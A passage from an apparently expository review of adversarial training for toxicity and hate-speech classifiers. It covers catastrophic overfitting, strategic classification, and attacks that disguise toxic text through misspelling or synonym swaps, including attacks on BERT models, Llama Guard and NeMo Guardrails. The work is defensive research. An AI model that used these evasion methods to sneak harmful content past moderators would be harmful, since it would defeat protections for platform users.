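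Kurakin and colleagues found that training on one attack slightly lowered accuracy against another, from 25.9% to 23.2% at the largest perturbation size. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* reports a loss of clean accuracy on Jigsaw that may be a similar effect, except that accuracy fell on ordinary comments rather than on a second attack. On ToxiGen, the same augmentation didn't reduce clean accuracy, and it raised accuracy on adversarial examples by 45.3 points for BERT and 58.9 for RoBERTa. The paper's explanation is that the Jigsaw classifiers relied on a few internal components, which retraining disrupted, while the ToxiGen classifiers relied on more of them.

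### Overfitting to an attack in image models

Researchers have trained image classifiers on generated attacks for years, and several well-known failures came from using a weak generator. The attacks change pixel values by amounts too small for people to notice. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

The fast gradient sign method finds the direction for each pixel that increases the classifier's loss $L$ on the correct label $y$, and moves the pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the direction each time. They are slower but usually reduce the classifier's accuracy much more.

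Kurakin and colleagues trained a large photo classifier on the one-step attack. It classified 87.0% of attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones, even though an attack shouldn't make images easier to classify. They attributed this to what they called label leaking, in which the attack uses the correct label to calculate its changes, and those changes are so simple that the network learns to read the label from them. The leaking disappeared when they used a one-step attack that doesn't need the correct label, but *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) later reported it with such an attack too.

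The network without label leaking resisted every one-step attack tested, so the gains carried over to some extent. But against one iterative attack at its largest size, it classified only 1.5% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for a network trained only on clean images. In moderation, a warning sign of label leaking would be a classifier that catches disguised posts more often than the originals.

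Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, then found that the network was less resistant even to one-step attacks than it had seemed. Its error rate was 26.6% on the attack used in training, but 64.8% when they moved each image a small random distance before taking the same single step. Training can reduce the loss either by making the network resist attacks or by making the attack method worse at finding changes that fool it. The second effect, called gradient masking, was large here, because the loss now curved so sharply around each image that the gradient pointed in a poor direction. Attacks calculated on this network were weaker even against networks with no such training.

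The same could happen with moderation generators that search against the classifier or learn from its mistakes. If the search finds few evasive posts after retraining, the classifier may have improved, or the search may have got worse. Fixed rewriting rules avoid this problem because they don't depend on the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues similarly made some of their training attacks independent of the model being trained, by calculating them on other networks. The highest error rate across a set of attacks from networks not used in training fell from 40.8% to about 34%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to about 24%.

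*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) described the most extreme failure, catastrophic overfitting. On a standard set of small images, a network trained on a one-step attack classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% of images under a strong iterative attack. Starting each training attack from a random point raised accuracy under the iterative attack to 44.01%, close to the 45.80% reported for much slower training on iterative attacks. Making the step too large reduced that accuracy to 0.00% again.

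Their explanation was that, without the random start, the attack changes each pixel by the full amount or not at all, so training never includes anything in between. A weak generator can therefore be good enough if its examples cover everything an attacker might do.

The collapse is easy to miss. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that it happens on both training and test images, while accuracy on the weak attack suddenly rises. The network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the images, so a test like MTTM's, which uses fresh output from the same generator, would show excellent results.

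Researchers are still studying catastrophic overfitting, and *SORA* (2026) lists random starts and variable step sizes among the attempts to prevent it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) followed one collapse by saving the network every 100 training batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also moved gradually between a robust version of the network and a collapsed one. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, although robustness fell by 69% to 77%, so minimizing the loss would barely push the network back toward the robust version. Testing with a three-step attack did not reveal the collapse, since accuracy against it rose to 86%.

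In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation much like the fingerprint problem. After a collapse, the attack's pixel changes contain patterns that reveal the image's class, and the network relies on these much as a sabotaged model relies on a hidden trigger. Their network used Wong's random start but allowed pixel changes twice as large. It classified 76.62% of images correctly under the training attack and none under the stronger attacks.

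These results don't show that moderation classifiers collapse in the same way. The image experiments recalculated the attack at every training step, while many moderation developers add one batch of examples and retrain. Text also has no equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel. But in the image experiments, classifiers that collapsed still scored well on clean data and on the generator's own output, and there is no reason to trust those scores more in moderation.

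### How unrealistic examples can still help

Generated examples may help against real evasion even if they don't imitate what people write, as long as they make every shortcut unreliable. Suppose a generator respells an insult in fifty random ways and distorts harmless words just as often. Odd spelling then no longer helps the classifier tell insults from harmless words. The classifier could memorise all fifty spellings, but it might instead learn to recover the intended word, and then it could also recognise a new spelling that a person invented. Which it does depends on the model and on how varied the examples are.

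Gains may also carry over because of how a classifier represents text. A neural classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions, and draws a boundary between harmful and harmless regions. A disguise moves a harmful post towards the harmless side. If random typos and human slang move posts in the same direction, a boundary that shifts to catch the typos will also catch the slang, even though the texts look different. The generated examples also have to move far enough, or the boundary won't reach the real ones.

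*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports results that fit this account. Training on unrealistic attacks worked well for detecting traffic from networks of hijacked computers, helped partly for text and did not help for malware. It helped more where the unrealistic attacks were more similar to the realistic ones in direction and distance. Three tasks can't establish a general rule, but realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate as unrealistic ones, so it matters whether training on unrealistic ones is enough.

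Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on attacks calculated on a few other networks, and it also did well against attacks they hadn't designed. They entered it in a 2017 competition where other teams submitted attacks. It came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. However, the organisers had chosen easy images, and the attackers could not yet study the network.

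### Why the target moves

Even a generator that matched today's evasive traffic perfectly might not match next month's, because people respond to the classifier. Hardt and colleagues model this as strategic classification, a game with two players. A jury publishes a classifier $f$, which gives $1$ for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. A contestant who starts with an input $x$ can change it to $y$ at a cost $c(x, y)$, and submits

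$$x^* = \arg\max_y \, [f(y) - c(x, y)].$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so the contestant makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. The jury's payoff is the probability that $f(x^*)$ matches the correct label of the original $x$. In moderation, the contestant is the evader, the jury is the platform, and the cost includes the evader's effort and the loss of readers who no longer understand the post.

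Suppose a scammer's payoff is 1 for an accepted post and −1 for a rejected one. Respelling the message lowers the payoff by 0.5, using coded wording lowers it by 1.5, and dropping the link lowers it by 3. The old classifier accepts all three versions, so every scammer respells. The platform then trains a new classifier on generated respellings, and recall on the earlier posts rises from 0% to 100%. The scammers switch to coded wording, and recall falls back to 0%. Retraining has reduced each scammer's payoff from 0.5 to −0.5, but that is still better than the −1 for a rejected post. If the classifier also caught coded wording, scammers could only get through by dropping the link, for a payoff of −2, so they would have no reason to disguise the message.

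This suggests that generators could also produce disguises that people could manage but haven't needed yet, but the platform would have to estimate how hard each disguise is to use. Hardt and colleagues used spam from a Brazilian social network to test classifiers designed to account for this difficulty. The classifiers beat a standard one even when few spammers adapted, but the researchers had to model the adaptation themselves.

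Platforms also don't publish their classifiers, so evaders have to guess from what gets blocked. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that a designer who assumes people fully know the classifier can go wrong when those people have only an estimate of it. The correct label may be in dispute too. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) argues that accuracy isn't well defined for user posts because they have no ground-truth labels.

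Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a more general framework that doesn't require knowing anyone's costs. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The performative risk is the model's average loss $\ell$ on the data that it brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)} \, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

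The decoupled performative risk, $\text{DPR}(\theta, \theta')$, is the average loss of a model $\theta'$ on data that results from deploying $\theta$. Testing a new classifier on yesterday's traffic measures this second quantity. Take the loss to be the share of evasive posts that a classifier misses, with invented figures for an old classifier $\theta_0$ and a retrained one $\theta_1$:

| Posts that people write while the platform runs | Missed by $\theta_0$ | Missed by $\theta_1$ |
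|---|---|---|
| the old classifier, $\theta_0$ | 60% | 40% |
| the retrained classifier, $\theta_1$ | 70% | 55% |

On yesterday's traffic, the gain is 20 points. After deployment, the platform's miss rate falls only from 60% to 55%, a gain of 5 points. The missing 15 points are the users' response:

$$\text{PR}(\theta_0) - \text{PR}(\theta_1) = [\text{DPR}(\theta_0, \theta_0) - \text{DPR}(\theta_0, \theta_1)] - [\text{DPR}(\theta_1, \theta_1) - \text{DPR}(\theta_0, \theta_1)].$$

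Running both classifiers on the new posts would show the retrained one ahead by 15 points. It performs better on current posts, but that gap overstates how much deploying it helped, because people wrote those posts to get past the retrained classifier.

The usual response is to keep retraining on the latest posts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this settles on a stable model, one that further retraining would not change, if the loss has a suitable shape and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Neither condition can be assumed here. A neural network's loss generally lacks that shape, and the scammers in the example all switched tactics at once. The framework also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, so it doesn't cover evaders who learn over time.

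Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from the best available once people's responses to it are taken into account. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), which models applicants who adapt to institutions' decisions, finds that faster retraining can even lead to a state in which gaming by unqualified applicants prevails.

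## Experiments that train on one generator and test on another

Several research groups have trained a classifier on one generator's output and tested it on another's. What the result shows depends on how different the two generators are. Most of the text generators in these experiments misspell words so that the classifier no longer recognises them, replace words with synonyms, or do both.

### Training on cheap attacks

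Dyrmishi and colleagues ran this kind of test on three text datasets, three network traffic datasets and one dataset of program files. In each domain, they trained classifiers on attacks that run quickly but ignore limits that real attackers face, then attacked the classifiers with slower methods that respect those limits.

The text classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The low-compute attack, DeepWordBug, finds the words that most influence the classifier's output and changes characters in them. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces such words with synonyms and tries to preserve grammar and meaning. The researchers trained each hardened classifier once on the original texts and then four times on attacked versions. They then ran TextFooler against every finished classifier, so the attack could search for new weaknesses. They also ran PWWS, another synonym attack, which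 none of the classifiers had trained on.

| Dataset | Trained against | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | Nothing | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| | Character changes | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| Film reviews | Nothing | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| | Character changes | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
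| | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| News topics | Nothing | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| | Character changes | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

On offensive tweets, training on character changes raised accuracy under TextFooler by 7.6 points, while training on TextFooler raised it by 31.7. This comparison favours TextFooler, because one classifier was tested on the generator it was trained on. PWWS is a fairer test because neither classifier had trained on it. Against PWWS, the gain from training on character changes was 36% of the gain from training on TextFooler for tweets, 48% for film reviews and 56% for news. So a fair amount, but far from all, of the benefit carried over from misspellings to synonyms.

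The attacks altered both offensive and inoffensive tweets, so a classifier couldn't score well by calling everything offensive. Training on character changes lowered ordinary accuracy on tweets by 3.9 points, although Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary accuracy as negligible. Their description is accurate for news.

They also continued the character training for up to 20 passes through the data instead of five, which gave the classifier about four times as many attacked texts. Accuracy under the two synonym attacks fluctuated but never reached the level achieved by five passes with TextFooler, so the additional character-attacked texts did not make up for the lack of synonym-attacked ones.

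In botnet detection, where the task is to spot traffic from hijacked computers, training on the attack that took less compute worked as well against the realistic attack as training on the realistic attack itself. The first attack, PGD, is an iterative method like those in the image experiments and changes the features of a traffic record freely. None of its examples met the requirement that total bytes equal connections times bytes per connection, as they must in real traffic. The realistic attack, FENCE, adjusts related features together. Before hardening, the three detectors caught 0%, 71% and 85% of the botnet traffic that FENCE had altered. After training on either attack, all three caught 100%. Training on PGD also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less, lowering AUROC by at most 1.2 points, compared with up to 8.1 for FENCE.

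But these perfect scores come only from botnet traffic, and AUROC doesn't show whether the hardened detectors also flagged more harmless traffic. One of the detectors started with an AUROC of only 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

Malware detection showed the opposite result. The realistic attack, AIMED, modifies a malicious program and runs it on an isolated machine to check that it still works. The original detector caught 76.3% of these modified programs. Training on AIMED's versions of 1,500 programs raised this to 95.2%, while training on each of three attacks that need less computation left it between 75.4% and 76.8%. Using 6,000 examples from these simpler attacks instead of 1,500 made no difference. One of them produced only examples that followed the known rules of the file format, but it helped no more than the ones that broke them.

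### Direction, strength and coverage

To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks move an example. For text they used the classifier's internal representation, and for the other tasks the features themselves. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks move an example the same way and 0 when their directions are at right angles. For strength they defined a ratio that they call aggressiveness:

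$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}.$$

Here $D$ is distance, $x$ is the original example and $\hat{x}$ is the attacked version. The neighbour $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the classifier correctly places in the attacker's target class. For a toxic comment, that would be the nearest comment correctly classified as harmless. A value of 1 means that the attacked version is as far from the original as that neighbour is.

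| Task | Similarity of direction | Strength of cheap attack | Strength of realistic attack | Protection from cheap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (tweets and reviews) | 0.89–0.92 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 | Partial |
| Botnets | 0.88–0.97 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.09–0.54 | Full |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

Malware clearly differs from the text and botnet cases on both measures. But neither measure explains why training on the attack that needs less compute protected fully against FENCE and only partly against TextFooler. The two text attacks were about as similar to each other in direction as the botnet attacks were, and more similar in strength. On two of the botnet datasets, FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD did.

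Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore also consider coverage. TextFooler's examples spread over a larger region than DeepWordBug's, so training on DeepWordBug's misspellings left parts of that region undefended. On offensive tweets, TextFooler's spread score was about twice as high, but the score adds up each example's distance from the centre of its group, so it would also be higher if TextFooler had produced more examples. In botnet detection, both attacks on the detector relied most heavily on the same feature, a count of bytes sent over one network port, so learning to resist changes to that feature protected the detector from both.

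The explanation is plausible, but the researchers devised it after seeing the results. It does suggest that a team with some real evasive posts could check, before training anything, whether its generator moves posts in the same direction, as far and over the same region as real evaders do. Dyrmishi and colleagues also propose using captured examples to steer an attack that takes little compute.

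### Misspelling as a realistic disguise

The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" fit moderation badly. Dyrmishi and colleagues count a text attack as realistic if the result keeps the original's meaning, overlaps with its wording, is grammatical and doesn't look suspicious. To test for realism, they ran a proofreading program over attacked texts that had fooled the classifier. It filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's texts but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

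Misspelling is one of the most common ways people disguise messages to evade moderation. Wang and colleagues derived eleven rules from real messages, and six of them change characters.

Synonym substitution may well be the less realistic form of evasion, because a search for words that get past a classifier can easily remove the insult. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attack turned "incompetent idiots" into "capable geeks". Sinha and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's output did little to help against human attackers.

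For moderation, the text experiment shows that training on misspellings gives partial protection against synonyms, not that unrealistic examples fail against realistic evasion. Training on synonyms and testing on misspellings would have been at least as relevant, but Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't attack any of the hardened text classifiers with character changes.

### Unseen attacks with familiar parts

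Two studies from Amazon report much better protection against attacks that they call unseen. In the earlier one, *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT-type classifier of offensive tweets on the output of five published attacks, including DeepWordBug, TextFooler and PWWS. They then tested it against their own attack, ToxicTrap, which had fooled the original classifier on 72.2% of attempts and fooled the retrained one on 6.1%. Training on ToxicTrap's own output gave less protection, lowering the attack's success rate only to 11.2%.

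This is less surprising given how much ToxicTrap has in common with the training attacks. It inserts, deletes and swaps characters, replaces some with lookalikes, and swaps words for near neighbours in a standard map of word meanings. TextBugger, one of the five training attacks, does all of this, and another draws on the same 20 neighbours for each word. All six attacks also choose which words to change in much the same way, by ranking them by their influence on the classifier. ToxicTrap was a new combination, but its parts were in the training data, and Bespalov and colleagues themselves suggest that shared patterns explain the result.

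The training also lowered average recall over the three classes (harmless, offensive and hateful) from 0.71 to 0.64 on ordinary tweets. About four fifths of the tweets in this dataset are offensive or hateful, so a classifier can flag more of them without making many more errors, which wouldn't be true on a platform. The attack started only from toxic tweets that the classifier recognised in their original form, so the 6.1% excludes any that it missed even without a disguise. Protection was much weaker on the larger Jigsaw dataset, where training on ToxicTrap's own output reduced its success rate only from 99.3% to 60.3%.

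Zhu and colleagues then built a dataset by running 25 attack recipes (20 variants of ToxicTrap and the same five published attacks) against three toxicity classifiers, which produced 936,742 disguised texts. They removed duplicates, ungrammatical or unnatural texts, and texts that either of two models classified as non-toxic, which left 264,672. In samples of 200 texts, annotators judged 88.5% of the raw texts toxic and 94.2% of those left after filtering.

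Adding the training part of this dataset to ordinary Jigsaw comments cut DistilBERT's evasion rate from 75.0% to 14.6%. Zhu and colleagues describe this as robustness to unseen attacks, but they don't report leaving any of the 25 recipes out of training. The training and test texts seem to differ only in which comments the recipes rewrote. If so, the test resembles the MTTM paper's, but with 25 related generators instead of one.

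The test texts were also fixed, because the recipes had generated them to fool other classifiers and nobody reran the search against the retrained ones. Reusing texts this way can make a test much easier to pass. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, texts that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa classifiers on ToxiGen fooled Llama Guard 2, a larger moderation model from Meta, only 8% to 15% of the time. An attack aimed directly at Llama Guard 2 succeeded on 80% of texts.

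Zhu and colleagues did test altered harmless text, which many studies leave out. They ran the same recipes in reverse on harmless comments, changing each one until a classifier flagged it as toxic. The table shows the results of retraining DistilBERT and detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

| Classifier | Training data added to Jigsaw | Disguised toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged |
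|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Nothing | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| | Unfiltered disguised texts | 16.6% | 76.3% |
| | Filtered disguised texts | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| | Filtered toxic and harmless texts, in balance | 16.3% | 53.0% |
| detoxify | Nothing | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| | Unfiltered disguised texts | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| | Filtered disguised texts | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| | Filtered toxic and harmless texts, in balance | 22.9% | 4.0% |

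After training on disguised toxic texts alone, DistilBERT caught 85% of such texts but also flagged 75% of the altered harmless ones. Its average accuracy on the two groups was 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The harmless texts are unusually hard because the search kept only those that had fooled a classifier. Even so, the share of them flagged rose from 56% to 75%, which means that part of the gain in catching toxic texts came from treating the alterations themselves as toxic.

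Adding altered harmless texts to the training data removed most of this problem. With equal weight on both kinds, DistilBERT flagged slightly fewer harmless texts than it had before any adversarial training, and its evasion rate rose by less than two points. For detoxify, false alarms fell from 23.0% to 4.0% and the evasion rate didn't rise. The detoxify percentages fit a set of 126 texts, not the 1,575 altered Jigsaw comments that the paper lists, so the drop may amount to only 24 texts. But false alarms fell for both classifiers, and a generator that can disguise toxic posts can usually disguise harmless ones too. There is therefore little reason to leave altered harmless texts out of the training data.

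The filtering made almost no difference. An equal number of unfiltered texts worked about as well, although roughly twice as many of them were no longer toxic. Wrong labels at that rate seem to do little harm, at least on a test like this one.

Zhu and colleagues also tested several existing moderation systems on the altered Jigsaw comments. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, using GPT-3.5, missed only 8.9% of the toxic comments but flagged 60.3% of the harmless ones. The first version of Llama Guard missed 77.2% of the toxic comments and flagged 3.5% of the harmless ones. Ranking the two by evasion rate alone would be misleading, because it would favor NeMo Guardrails despite its many false positives. Both systems are now out of date.

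### Different defences for different datasets

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) compared augmentation with two other defences against an attack that uses the classifier's internals to choose replacement words. Before any defence, accuracy under this attack was close to zero. One of the other defences switched off the two internal components that contributed most to the attack's success. The other was adversarial training on a different attack, FGM, which shifts the numbers representing each word in a single step and never produces readable text.

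| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off two components | 66.0% | 73.1% | 29.1% | 29.8% |
| One-step adversarial training | 42.7% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Augmentation | 65.8% | 59.1% | 45.3% | 58.9% |

Augmentation was the best defence on ToxiGen. On Jigsaw, switching off two components worked slightly better than augmentation for BERT and much better for RoBERTa. It also lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 and 10.9 points for augmentation.

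That loss is worse than it sounds because only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments were toxic. A classifier that flagged nothing would have been right 92.1% of the time, but the augmented RoBERTa classifier was right only 83.6% of the time. Even if it missed every toxic comment, it must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the harmless ones.

The Jigsaw scores under attack are also weak evidence about evasion. The attack altered both toxic and harmless comments. It fooled BERT on 5,026 of 7,400, but only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic, so at least 88% of the successful attacks made BERT flag a harmless comment. This may be why switching off components worked so well there, since those components mostly detect toxicity and a classifier without them flags less. The successful attacks on ToxiGen were more balanced, at least against RoBERTa, where about 45% involved toxic texts.

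Of the three defences, only one-step training was tested against a different kind of generated attack from the one used in training. It raised accuracy under the test attack from nearly zero to between 35% and 69%, with no loss of clean accuracy. But these figures come from the point in training where accuracy under that attack was highest. On Jigsaw, one more pass through the data reduced RoBERTa from 69.0% to 12.4% and BERT from 42.7% to 10.9%, while clean accuracy stayed above 93%. This drop looks much like the catastrophic overfitting in the image experiments, although the paper attributes it to the classifiers' reliance on a few components.

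### Hand-written tests

Similar experiments have used tests written by people rather than by an automatic generator. HateCheck is a collection of 3,728 short texts for testing hate speech classifiers. Its creators interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote texts or templates for 29 types of test in 11 classes. The negation class, for example, includes both hateful and harmless sentences. The class for unusual spellings has five types of test, and all of its texts are hateful. Most of the other tests in HateCheck do not involve disguised text.

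In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on one of two collections of tweets and then on part of HateCheck. They did this many times, each time holding out a different part of HateCheck: one type of test, one whole class of tests, or all texts about one of the seven groups it covers. Holding out one type of spelling test leaves the other four in the training data, while holding out the whole spelling class leaves none.

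Accuracy rose significantly on held-out types of test and even more on held-out groups, where the templates stay the same and only the group's name changes. It fell slightly on held-out classes, but not statistically significantly. Performance on ordinary tweets fell significantly. The classifiers had learned to handle variations on examples they had seen, but had learned little that helped with a new class of problem.

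Luz de Araujo and Roth also looked at the tweets whose scores changed the most. For an abusive tweet containing a misspelt slur, training raised the classifier's probability for the correct label from 5% to almost 100%. But the trained classifier also gave a harmless tweet asking for a scholarship a probability of nearly 100% of being hateful, because its author had put spaces between the letters. Every oddly spelt text in HateCheck is hateful, so the classifier had learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate. Zhu and colleagues reduced this same mistake by adding altered harmless texts.

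The follow-up study, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), extended the design to three tasks outside moderation: judging sentiment, recognising paraphrases and answering questions about a passage. It scored each model by the harmonic mean of its results on the tests and on ordinary data, so a model had to do well on both to score highly. The table shows the change in that score, in points, after training on a mixture of ordinary data and tests.

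| Task | Tests of types seen in training | Types held out | Whole classes held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +21.2 | +18.0 | +7.1 |
| Paraphrases | +19.3 | +3.2 | −2.1 |
| Reading comprehension | +23.8 | −1.0 | −3.2 |

All three tasks showed gains of around 20 points on familiar types of test. Most evaluations of augmentation use only such tests, but these gains alone don't show that the sentiment model had learned something general while the reading model had learned almost nothing general.

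The mix of training data also affected performance on ordinary questions. When the last stage of training used only the tests, the share of ordinary reading questions that the model answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Training on ordinary data first and then on a mixture preserved ordinary performance best, though performance still usually fell a little. This suggests keeping ordinary posts in every stage of retraining a moderation classifier, as MTTM did.

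### From a second generator to people

These experiments can show transfer between generators, and a gain means more when the two generators have less in common. ToxicTrap was built from parts already familiar from training. Moving from misspellings to synonyms was a larger change, and the gain shrank accordingly. A stricter test would leave a whole kind of change out of training, as Luz de Araujo and Roth did with HateCheck's classes. It would also disguise harmless posts and compare classifiers at equal false positive rates. None of these experiments did all three.

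Even such a test would cover only the kinds of evasion that generators produce. The text attacks in these experiments start from an existing text, make limited changes and usually stop as soon as the classifier mislabels the result. ToxicTrap's recommended version alters at most a tenth of the words. A person can write a new text instead, use slang that only a particular community understands, or refer to something that readers already know. A classifier could resist every attack in this section and still miss such posts.

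When gains from training on one generator don't carry over to another, the result is equally hard to interpret, because people's disguises may be closer to the first generator's. For example, training on generated misspellings might raise recall by 40 points on posts that people misspell and by 8 points on posts that they reword. On a platform where 70% of the disguised posts are misspelt and the rest reworded, recall on evasive traffic would rise by 30.4 points. On a platform where only 10% are misspelt, it would rise by 11.2 points. Testing on a synonym generator can at best estimate the 8-point gain. Estimating the 40-point gain and each platform's share of misspelt posts requires posts that people wrote.

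## Experiments with people recruited to fool the classifier

Researchers can also pay people to fool a classifier, which resembles real evasion more closely than an automatic attack does. Most of these experiments run in rounds. People write texts that the current classifier gets wrong, the researchers retrain it on those texts, and people then attack the new version. Researchers can also test a generator this way, by training it on the attacks from one round and checking whether training the classifier on its output helps against the next round's attacks.

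### The Dynabench hate speech rounds

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran four such rounds on Dynabench, a website where people write examples against a live model. They trained 20 annotators and paid them £16 an hour. An annotator typed in a hateful or harmless text, saw the classifier's prediction at once and looked for wording it misclassified. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled disputes. The first classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 posts from 11 existing datasets. In total, the annotators wrote 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful.

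The task changed from round to round. In the first round, the annotators used whatever ideas they had. From the second round on, half of the texts were small edits that reversed the label of an existing text, for example by replacing the group under attack with the local council. The annotators made these edits without seeing how the classifier labelled them. In the last two rounds, they took ideas from hateful websites but had to change what they found substantially before entering it.

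The share of texts that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3% in the second and about 28% in each of the last two. These figures include both hateful texts that the classifier missed and harmless ones that it flagged. They are a poor measure of progress because the annotators became more skilled, which would raise the share, while half of the later texts came from people who couldn't see the classifier's verdict, which would lower it.

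Vidgen and colleagues also tested every classifier on texts held back from each round. About half of these texts were written by annotators whose work was not in the training data. The table shows macro F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed hate and false alarms and gives hateful and harmless texts equal weight.

| Human attacks in the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
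|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on the attacks from round 1 doubled the score on that round and raised the score on round 2 by 11.6 points. But the score fell by 3.2 points on round 3 and didn't change on round 4. So training on even human-written attacks can fail to help against later attacks from the same project.

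Adding the second round's texts helped much more, raising the scores on rounds 3 and 4 by about 14 points each. That round introduced the label-reversing edits, which the later rounds also contained, and a list of known weaknesses for the annotators to exploit. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Adding the third round's texts raised the score on round 4 by only about one more point.

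On HateCheck, the collection of hand-written tests from the last section, accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. The last classifier correctly classified about 95% of the hateful texts and 93% of the harmless ones, so it hadn't simply become more likely to flag text. The version trained on only the first round's attacks correctly classified about 91% of the hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones. However, HateCheck isn't fully independent of this training data, because it tests for weaknesses similar to those on the annotators' list.

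### Imitating recorded attacks

Rounds like these take months of paid work, so Sinha and colleagues tried to get more out of each one by training a generator on its attacks. They judged a generator by whether its output helped the classifier against later rounds of human attacks, which neither the generator nor the classifier had seen. If they had tested on the round the generator imitated, a generator could have scored well by copying that round closely.

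Their classifier was BERT-Large and their generator was T5, a language model of similar ability, so the gains couldn't come from a stronger model's knowledge. Both models are now well out of date. They used the Dynabench hate speech data and ANLI, a natural language inference dataset. Each ANLI item pairs a short passage (the premise) with a statement about it (the hypothesis), and the classifier has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. People wrote the hypotheses over three rounds to fool a classifier, and the first round supplied about 17,000 for training.

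Direct imitation, the simpler of the two imitation methods, trains the generator to produce the hypothesis that a human attacker wrote for a given premise and label. The generator can then write up to 100 new hypotheses for each premise. Hate speech examples have no premise, so the generator receives the first half of a text and completes it.

The other method, imitation with controlled exploration (ICE), tries harder to get the label right. A small second classifier reads the generator's internal activity while it writes and predicts the label of the unfinished text. Before each new word or word fragment, the generator's parameters change in ten small steps that reduce

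$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{copy}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ is high when the small classifier predicts the wrong label, and $L_{\text{copy}}$ is high when the text departs from the human attack. A lower $\lambda$ allows more departure. ICE mostly recombines phrases from existing attacks. For example, it combined a human attack about the population of Nassau County between 2010 and 2016 with another about a resort called Crystal Mountain to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

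Sinha and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. The first kind, which includes TextFooler, BERT-Attack and CT-GAN, starts from the human attacks but doesn't learn how people attack. TextFooler and BERT-Attack substitute words, while CT-GAN generates new text from the premise. For the second kind, the researchers ran their own two methods on ordinary examples instead of attacks, to check whether the attacks mattered.

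### Gains on later rounds

The table shows accuracy on ANLI. Every classifier had already trained on ordinary data and the human attacks from round 1.

| Generated examples added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
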